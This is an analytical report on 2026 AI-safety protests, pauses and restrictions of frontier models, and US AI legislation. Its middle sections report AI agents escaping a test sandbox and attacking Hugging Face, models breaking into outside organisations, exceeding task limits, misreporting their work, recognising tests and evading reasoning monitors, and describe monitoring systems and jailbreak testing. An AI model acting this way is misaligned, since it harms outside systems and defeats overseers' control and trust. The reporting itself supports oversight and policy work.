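Protesters asked for more than most of the scientists did, but few people joined them. London's two marches were among the largest, with Yeni Safak reporting more than 300 people in February 2026 and "hundreds" in November. San Francisco's largest was on 11 July. Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026) put the crowd at about 400, while Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*, which relied on the San Francisco Chronicle, said over 200. Hunter (2026), in *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*, photographed the march but gave no exact figure.

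| Date in 2026 | Place | People | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | London | Over 300 | Chief executives should publicly support a pause |
| March | San Francisco | Nearly 200, by the organiser's count | Each developer should promise to pause if all the others do |
| 11 July | San Francisco | 200 to 400 | The same promise |
| 17 September | San Francisco | Dozens | A pause, a global treaty and a local state of emergency |
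| 20 October | San Francisco, and 50 cities and campuses in all | About two dozen in San Francisco | A freeze until Congress sets rules |
| 14 November | San Francisco, with rallies planned in about 20 cities | About 150 | An American-Chinese treaty against superintelligence |
| November | London | Hundreds | A pause and tighter regulation |

Attendance did not grow steadily, even though the Hugging Face attack and the executives' warnings came after the July march. In *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, Torrez (2026) counted about two dozen people at the September rally, held next to a technology conference that had brought some 43,000 visitors to the city. The rally was on a Thursday morning, a bad time for a protest, so the figure may understate support. But none of the marches matched the largest meeting against Sentinel, probably because a frontier model has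 no nearby residents to object to it.

The demands changed during the year. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher who leads Stop the AI Race, at first asked only that each chief executive promise to pause if every other major developer credibly did the same. This avoids the competition problem because no company has to pause first. It also commits companies to so little that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" when a journalist raised the idea in January. But a conditional promise has no effect until every developer has made it and somebody can verify it, so the organisers turned to governments. By November, Enikos reports, they were asking Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to negotiate a treaty at a summit the following week.

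The September marchers also called on employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to resign and campaign for international limits, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026). There is no sign that the march led anyone to resign.

The October walkout had a broader base. Irreplaceable, the group that organised it, was founded by climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unionists, and people outside OpenAI's office held signs about data centres' water use and the power of technology companies (KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026)). A wide coalition can put more pressure on Congress, but it is harder to satisfy and may split if legislators act on water or jobs but not on frontier models.

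No release decision on the public record can be traced to any of these marches. Financial Express reported in July that the companies had not replied directly to the marchers' demand. OpenAI paused some of its training soon after the July march, but Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced it to. Amodei also gave the breach as a reason for his essay and did not credit the protesters. The protesters may have influenced journalists, employees or voters in ways that would not appear in a company's explanation. Aleesa Carbo, an AI researcher who marched in July, told the San Francisco Chronicle that demonstrations might not be enough by themselves but could lead people to contact their representatives.

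Protesters who object to data centres have one advantage over those who object to models. A data centre needs a physical site, and town or county officials can often refuse to let a company build there, although a refusal would not stop the release of a model that already exists.

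## Frontier models delayed, restricted or withdrawn in 2026

Several frontier models came out late or with some functions missing in 2026, and OpenAI twice stopped some of its training. In all but one case, the developers made these decisions themselves. Outside experts usually became involved afterwards, to find out what had gone wrong or to test a model that the company already planned to release.

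### Anthropic's restricted models, April to July

In April Anthropic decided not to offer its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) listed the decision among six developments it considered a warning about AI. Selected organisations got access instead. According to The Blaze, they included network and security companies such as Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorgan Chase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used free software. These organisations run or defend systems that many people depend on, so they could use the model to look for weaknesses before attackers had anything similar.

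Sceptics could point to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI said in 2019 was too risky to release because people could use it to mass-produce propaganda. OpenAI released the full model later that year, and it is very weak by today's standards. A developer's warning about its own product is therefore poor evidence of danger. But claims about hacking are easier to check than claims about propaganda, because people can test whether a software flaw flagged by the model exists.

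On 12 June the US government used an export-control order to suspend access to two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Access returned 19 days later, on 1 July. Export controls are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign adversaries. They are a poor way to judge reliability, because they can block a reliable model that would help a hostile army and miss an unreliable one that wouldn't. Still, the order shows that Washington could stop a frontier model quickly without a new law from Congress. The developers themselves ordered the later stops.

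### The Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's first pause

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models got onto the internet from an environment that should have isolated them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face's. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to a research model that the company used only internally. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents had probably caused it.

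OpenAI then stopped all research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, and restarted them one by one as it made them more secure. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The company explained these steps on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

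OpenAI acknowledged that it had not monitored every run in which models used tools, because it had focused on the work it considered riskiest. It now required monitoring for all such training and testing with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its best public model at the time. The system should raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the alarm concerns a critical security boundary, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A serious breach might therefore continue for about an hour after detection. In July, OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

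OpenAI said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Some of that cost is permanent, because monitoring will continue long after the pause. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use to produce their output.

Outside scientists had warned for years that developers might lose control of their models, but OpenAI stopped only after another company's model escaped. The escape made the risk hard to dismiss as speculation. In the terms of the delay inequality, it raised OpenAI's estimate of pᵢ, the probability of a loss if the company carried on.

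### What METR and Redwood Research could find out

OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate the incident. By 29 July, METR and Redwood Research were assessing how the models had behaved, according to an update to OpenAI's notice (2026). CrowdStrike had been advising OpenAI since early in its response.

Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI did not pay them, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. METR published their findings on 26 August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that roughly 700 of the agents had attacked Hugging Face. People had believed that only one or two agents were responsible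 for the attack.

This was a valuable correction, and the public might not have got it from OpenAI alone. However, OpenAI controlled the investigators' access and could remove information from what they published. The investigators stated that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. That is reassuring if readers trust the investigators, but OpenAI still had a say in what the public could read.

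METR wanted much more. The Decoder reports that it called for independent investigations of such incidents, with deep access to the company. Investigators would establish which models were involved, whether they had deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the part of training that caused the behaviour and judge whether the developer's remedy would work. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months. Air-crash investigations in the United States can also take that long, and investigators can start them without the airline's permission.

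The METR report came out after the two-week pause had ended, too late to affect the decision to pause. OpenAI published its own technical report the same day, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that the company still had not disclosed everything. Two days later OpenAI restarted its largest training run. It had said that the outside assessment would inform its own report, so METR and Redwood may have influenced the new safeguards. But OpenAI itself judged the safeguards good enough, and neither organisation could have stopped the restart.

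### Anthropic's pause

Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on 30 July. Its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests, the first of them in April. The company said in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. PBS (2026) reported that the company's stated policy was to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

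A pause of this kind doesn't necessarily stop work on the next model. Fortune (2026) reported in early September that OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused training while they investigated their incidents, and that both were also said to be working on more powerful models. A company can stop the training that might hurt outsiders and continue the rest. This is a sensible precaution, but it disappoints anyone who wanted the companies to stop making their models more capable.

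Outside experts had no public role in Anthropic's decision. An agreement gave METR's researchers nearly the same access as an employee, but not until the autumn.

### The limits on GPT-6 Astra

While OpenAI was still dealing with the July incident, it found that its next flagship model, Astra, might be unusually dangerous. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, the highest level in its own safety rules. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

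OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to reduce the risks of a model at the High level sufficiently before release. At the Critical level, one step higher, OpenAI must also do so during development, even if it never plans to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, recommends safeguards, and senior management can approve or reject its recommendations. A committee of the board oversees the decisions, but the framework gives no one outside OpenAI a veto.

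OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was Critical. The model had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. Because it might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 serious flaws made public more recently, and it again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. During that test it found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also watched it break through the defences of a hardened web browser.

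Two days later OpenAI began to release Astra, but at first only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber functions. OpenAI planned to offer them later to more people who defend computer systems. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI hoped to sell its models for cyber defence and considered this a critical source of revenue, so the restriction cost it potential sales. But it probably cost much less than holding back the whole model, since OpenAI could still sell Astra's other functions.

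The restriction also depended on Astra refusing people who should not have its help. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. That is a big improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If ten attempts were independent and each had an 8.5% chance of success, there would be about a 59% chance that at least one succeeded (1 − 0.915¹⁰). OpenAI also uses separate filters and watches suspicious accounts, so a request that gets past the model may still fail.

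The evidence that Astra would behave safely was weaker. OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking tasks, along with a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked those systems in 56% of the tests and Astra never did. *Path to Astra* does not report the number of tests, so readers cannot use the rule of three to estimate an upper limit on how often Astra might still do so.

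The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, ran simulations with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. A pre-release version of Astra attacked targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). OpenAI, by contrast, had said that Astra was far more likely than Sol to stay within its authorised scope. Both results may be correct because the tests were different, but a customer who had read only OpenAI's would have trusted the model too much.

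The institute reported this on 28 September, 25 days after the release began. OpenAI may have seen the results earlier, but the public had not. The institute tests models by agreement with their developers and cannot block a release.

### The September pause

On 20 September an OpenAI model in training got limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company had also disclosed that its agents had visited government websites without authorisation. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to the Russian outlet The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

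OpenAI says its own monitoring caught the model this time. In July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were behind it. If OpenAI's account is right, the safeguards it added during the first pause helped, though they did not prevent the escape.

OpenAI has since built a system called Control Room, which can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a person or monitoring program deciding to intervene. A breach that nobody detects can still continue for days. OpenAI also now imposes something like a licensing requirement on its own researchers, though it faces no such requirement itself. Every research job needs permission from Control Room before the model produces anything, and any job in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety justification. The models stop if Control Room fails.

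OpenAI decided alone when to stop and when to resume. Amodei's essay had appeared eight days before the incident, and Altman had publicly agreed with it, which may have made restraint easier to defend inside the company than a few months earlier. Still, the incident explains the timing much better than the essay does.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company's own researchers had raised concerns about whether the model stayed within the limits of its task and told users accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing its tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

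Journalists disagreed about whether this was a delay or a cancellation. The Wall Street Journal, which reported the story first, wrote that OpenAI was shelving the model. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, expected only a delay. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and GPT-6.1 seems never to have come out under its own name. Depending on which October date OpenAI had planned, its customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for a new flagship.

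OpenAI's explanation is fairly credible because it is specific and embarrassing. A company would rather announce a new model than a failed one, particularly the day before its annual developer conference. But AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement, when their companies were under pressure to answer for the misuse of their models, so a display of restraint may have been useful. The British institute's results for GPT-6 Astra also came out on the day of the announcement, but they concerned the earlier model, and only the date and a similar fault link them to the decision.

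Several scientists gave their views the next day in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but said such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it had failed might not fix the underlying problem, and asked for evidence that any improvement held up beyond those tests.

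Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield also welcomed it, but he wanted governments to set enforceable rules and thought slowing down was not the point. He complained that the more AI companies talked about slowing down, the less changed. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone was debating the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes failed.

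Baronchelli also noted that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely GPT-6.1 was to cause harm. This limits the significance of the scientists' approval. They could agree that a model with these faults should stay off the market, but they couldn't tell whether it was worse than models OpenAI was already selling. His own research suggests another difficulty, which is that groups of agents can behave in ways that tests of a single agent don't reveal.

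### The release of GPT-6.2

OpenAI published its test results for GPT-6.2 Astra on the day of the release, and thezvi discusses them in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether models behave as intended. But it was more likely to omit known obstacles when it reported on its work, a fault similar to one that had delayed GPT-6.1. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. In some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read a model's written reasoning, which are one of OpenAI's main protections.

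These comparisons make it hard to argue that OpenAI had solved the problem. But they are with GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show whether the extra weeks produced something better than GPT-6.1. thezvi credits the company with reporting the results plainly but thinks OpenAI's monitoring has lost much of its value, or soon will.

One outside group got OpenAI to change the model before the release. SecureBio, an organisation that tests whether AI could help people misuse biology, received access on 26 October. Its researchers switched off OpenAI's separate biological filters and asked the model for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. It refused only 2.1% of these requests, although earlier models had refused all of them. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the group told OpenAI about the problem on 30 October, and a week later OpenAI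 supplied a version that refused every request. With the filters on, every version refused all the requests.

The outsiders' warning was probably decisive, because OpenAI then made the change in exactly the place they had identified. They also had time to check it before delivering their final report on 13 November, four days before the release. By contrast, METR had arrived after the damage in July, and the British institute's results became public after Astra was on sale. But SecureBio had asked for a small change that OpenAI could make in a week without missing its launch. If OpenAI had refused, SecureBio had no power to insist.

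### The staff dispute of November

Some employees thought the companies were still moving too fast. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said executives told him the same in private but softened their language for the press. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on making models behave as intended, publicly agreed with him, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

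On 24 November Axios reported a wider dispute at Anthropic and OpenAI over models that neither company had released. Its sources were more than two dozen unnamed people with knowledge of the internal discussions. They said the new models were far more capable than anything on sale, and that controlling them in tests had been difficult, "if not impossible" (quoted in Farrell, 2026, *Staff at Anthropic and Open AI sound alarm on advanced models*). Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. The companies were also discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use.

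Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises the two main technical worries. The first is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, so a capable model may learn to cheat or get around its restrictions if that earns the reward. The second is that models increasingly hide their reasoning, and the most advanced ones reportedly wrote misleading explanations to satisfy the people checking them. If both are true, more testing may not help much, because a dangerous model could pass.

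OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic replied that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security. Some employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety, but IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* notes that the report did not include the executives' response.

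The technical claims are easier to believe than the personal ones. OpenAI's own results had just shown that GPT-6.2 was better at recognising tests and evading monitors. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, had said publicly in September that models could increasingly tell when people were watching them. The charge about executives' motives depends on unnamed employees, and two dozen people may not be typical of two large companies.

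Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic had also urged caution. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called for a limit on the most powerful systems until there were reliable ways to control them, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). After Anthropic's stock-market debut, Amodei had promised that the company would not speed up training or release until it was confident enough that its models were safe and under human control. This left Anthropic to decide how much confidence was enough. He also said the company would not give in to pressure from business or politicians, as The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* reports.

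Anthropic also told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The July attack is good evidence for this, because OpenAI had never released the model most responsible for it, so a veto over releases would not have prevented the attack. A developer that holds a model back may lose some sales but keep much of the benefit, since it can still use the model for research. A mathematician had recently used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and Exame reports that specialists had formally checked the proof.

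Two Democrats in Congress, neither of whom could do much alone, responded to the Axios report. Representative Greg Casar of Texas said the public should hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until the following year. OpenAI had begun offering a version of GPT-6.2 Sol, Astra's cheaper companion, to ordinary ChatGPT users the day before the report. By the start of December, neither company had announced a general halt to training or releases.

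| Stop in 2026 | Trigger | Who decided | Length | Outcome | Part played by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic's concern about public access | Anthropic | Still in force at the end of April | Restriction to selected organisations | Partners could use the model |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Export-control order | US government | 19 days | Access restored on 1 July | No public role |
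| OpenAI's training, July and August | Hugging Face incident | OpenAI | Two weeks for the latest models, and until 28 August for the largest run | Training resumed with more monitoring | METR and Redwood investigated after the pause had begun |
| Anthropic's riskier training and cyber tests, summer | Break-ins at three organisations | Anthropic | Several weeks | Stricter rules for tests | No public role |
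| GPT-6 Astra's cyber functions, September | Critical rating for hacking | OpenAI | No end date announced | Release with restrictions | The UK institute tested a pre-release version and reported after the launch |
| OpenAI's most capable models, 20 September | A model in training reached the internet | OpenAI | 11 days | Training resumed without internet access | No public role |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Failed internal safety tests | OpenAI | Two and a half to seven weeks until its successor | Apparently cancelled in favour of GPT-6.2 | Scientists commented afterwards, and SecureBio tested the successor |

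## Laws, lawsuits and industry money, 2024 to 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic made nearly all the decisions about delaying their own models, because few laws let anyone else delay them. California's legislature tried to enact such a law in 2024.

### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost over $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, probably more than any model then on sale had needed. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and make sure it could shut the model down completely.

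The bill would have required the developer to test before release whether the model could cause or help to cause a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It would have prohibited release if there was an "unreasonable risk" of such a harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year.

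Developers would not have needed a licence and would have judged for themselves whether the risk was unreasonable, though the attorney general could have asked a court to overrule their judgement. An earlier draft would have set up a state body to oversee developers, but legislators dropped that body in August 2024 after Anthropic and others objected. Legislators also limited fines to violations that caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety.

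Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported the bill. They thought AI might soon pose severe risks, and that the bill required little more than the safety tests companies had already promised. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies also urged the governor to sign it. Anthropic did not formally endorse the amended version but said its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

LeCun and Ng opposed the bill, arguing as they had against the 2023 pause letter that governments should regulate harmful uses and leave the underlying technology alone. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, argued that the bill would punish developers for what other people did with their models. She feared that companies would stop publishing the models that universities rely on. Li had recently founded an AI company with money from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned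 against the bill.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it too. OpenAI said that the federal government should deal with such risks, and that a state law might drive engineers out of California. Meta gives away some of its models and cannot recall the copies. The final bill partly addressed this problem by requiring developers to shut down only the copies they still controlled. But it also required them to take reasonable care to prevent anyone from modifying a model to cause a critical harm, which is very hard to do once anyone can download the model.

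Both houses passed the bill by wide margins, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he objected to rules based on a model's size and cost. He wrote that a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. He noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California.

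Newsom's point about small models is a reason for a broader law rather than no law. His point about basic uses is better, since a model that summarises emails does not need the same precautions as one that runs a power station. But a single frontier model can do both, and the developer cannot know at release what every customer will use it for.

The bill's ban on release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but the duties that began before training might have helped.

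### What the states required instead

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts that included Li to advise on AI rules. Wiener drew on their report for a milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Since January 2026, the largest developers have had to publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation.

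SB 53 gives some legal force to a developer's promises. If a company's framework rules out releasing a certain kind of model, the state can fine the company for releasing one. But the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and explains why.

New York's RAISE Act sets similar duties from January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The legislature first passed a version that, like SB 1047, banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Hochul negotiated the ban out of the final law. Neither state's law lets an official block a release. Illinois has also passed a frontier-safety law, SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, lists it with the other two as a closely related statute in a passage on transparency, outside audits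 and incident reports.

In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed a law that would have required safety plans and incident reports from the largest developers. It cleared a House committee without dissent. The White House then sent the state Senate's majority leader a letter saying it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). So a White House letter could defeat even a bill that gave nobody the power to block a release.

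Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but developers do not need the Commission's approval before release.

### The federal proposals

Several proposals in Congress would let the federal government stop a frontier model. Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts and Republican Jay Obernolte of California, who has a graduate degree in AI, introduced the most detailed one, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, called the bill a "positive step" in the Los Angeles Times article *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026).

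The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyber weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. A fall in share prices does not count as damage. "Imminent" means "present or impending".

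The Secretary could issue a 45-day provisional order on a preliminary judgement, though the developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. Together, the two orders could stop a model for 135 days without renewal, much longer than any pause OpenAI chose in 2026. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court in Washington.

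Outside experts would get a formal role through "independent verification organizations" licensed by the Commerce Department. The largest developers would have to hire one and show it their unredacted records on request. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary. It would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had spotted the fault and the developer had ignored its advice. This would give the verifier a reason to be strict even though the developer pays it.

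The verifiers would apply a broader test than the Secretary, asking whether a developer's precautions are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model could fail this test without presenting an imminent risk, and then the emergency power would not apply. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to make companies close such gaps in their precautions earlier.

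Two other House members, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced a "kill switch" bill on the same day. It would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down, and would allow the Department of Homeland Security to order a shutdown in emergencies such as a loss of control. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the government's cybersecurity agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered.

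Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would give developers a legal duty to design their products to prevent catastrophes. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the bill would also let the government block models it judged unsafe, and that companies could challenge the government in court. The senators had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who should test the models.

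Anthropic wrote its own draft bill and showed it privately to legislators. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could seek to suspend a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge to do so. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

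| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Commerce Secretary | Preliminary judgement for 45 days, then a written finding. The Secretary must justify the order at a hearing |
| Senate negotiators' draft | A model that the government judges unsafe | The government, subject to a challenge in federal court | Still under negotiation in September |
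| "Kill switch" bill | Loss of control and certain other emergencies | Department of Homeland Security | The cybersecurity agency would define the incidents |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The department must persuade the judge that the risk is foreseeable and imminent |

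Anthropic had a reason to want a judge involved. In June the Commerce Department had used export controls to force it to suspend two models. Anthropic said the action followed a report by researchers at Amazon, one of its investors, who had got past one model's safeguards. A judge would protect a company from a hasty or political order but would also slow down a justified one. If a model is attacking other computers, it can do a lot of damage during that delay.

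Neither the FRONTIER Act nor Anthropic's draft requires a developer to prove that its model is safe before release. Suppose experts run 1,000 independent tests and the model never attacks outside systems. By the rule of three, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, so an official who could license only proven models might well refuse it. But to act against the model, the Commerce Secretary would have to show an imminent catastrophe, and 1,000 clean tests are no evidence of one. The government therefore could not act against a model merely because it was unproven.

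Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would prohibit the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. Nobody would have to prove that a particular model was dangerous. But the bill would also stop a great deal of harmless work. Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, which OpenAI and Anthropic say their models already do.

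### After the midterm elections

None of these proposals had become law by early December. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 10 September, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, expected a bill from the Senate talks as early as the following week, but by 29 September the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

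In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, with majorities of 56–44 in the Senate and at least 259–173 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). All pending bills expire when the new Congress meets in January, so their sponsors must reintroduce them. President Trump can veto whatever passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Some Republicans have backed AI safety bills, but it is far from clear that so many would defy Trump on one.

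The parties also disagree about state laws. The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan published a plan to let stricter state laws stand, and Obernolte had not agreed to the change. Companies want a single national rule. A trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. This estimate is a weak basis for a law because $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster use of AI, which the group assumes (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

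Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* says this contradicts the company's June statement that states should keep their authority "absent a strong federal law". The two are consistent if the draft counts as a strong law, but Bullock's comparison with the FRONTIER Act gives reason to doubt that it does.

The Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus in early December on what a final bill should contain. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that wants mandatory audits, was still more hopeful than a year earlier because the public was paying more attention and several states had passed their own laws.

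### The White House accord

The companies had only a voluntary agreement with the federal government, which Trump signed on 29 September with Altman, Amodei, Musk and the chief executives of Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. It relies mainly on internal and external auditors to assess safety, and Trump has described his approach as "self-policing". Nobody can use the agreement to block a release, and a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty.

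A public promise of outside scrutiny may still have some effect, because a chief executive who made it beside the president would find it harder to refuse all scrutiny later. But OpenAI's agreements with evaluators show how little access a company can grant and still claim to comply.

### The lawsuits

A court can act before a new AI law passes if a developer has broken an existing law. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He said the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, which would break California's unfair competition law. It also alleges that OpenAI's unsafe testing is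 a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms or endangers a whole community.

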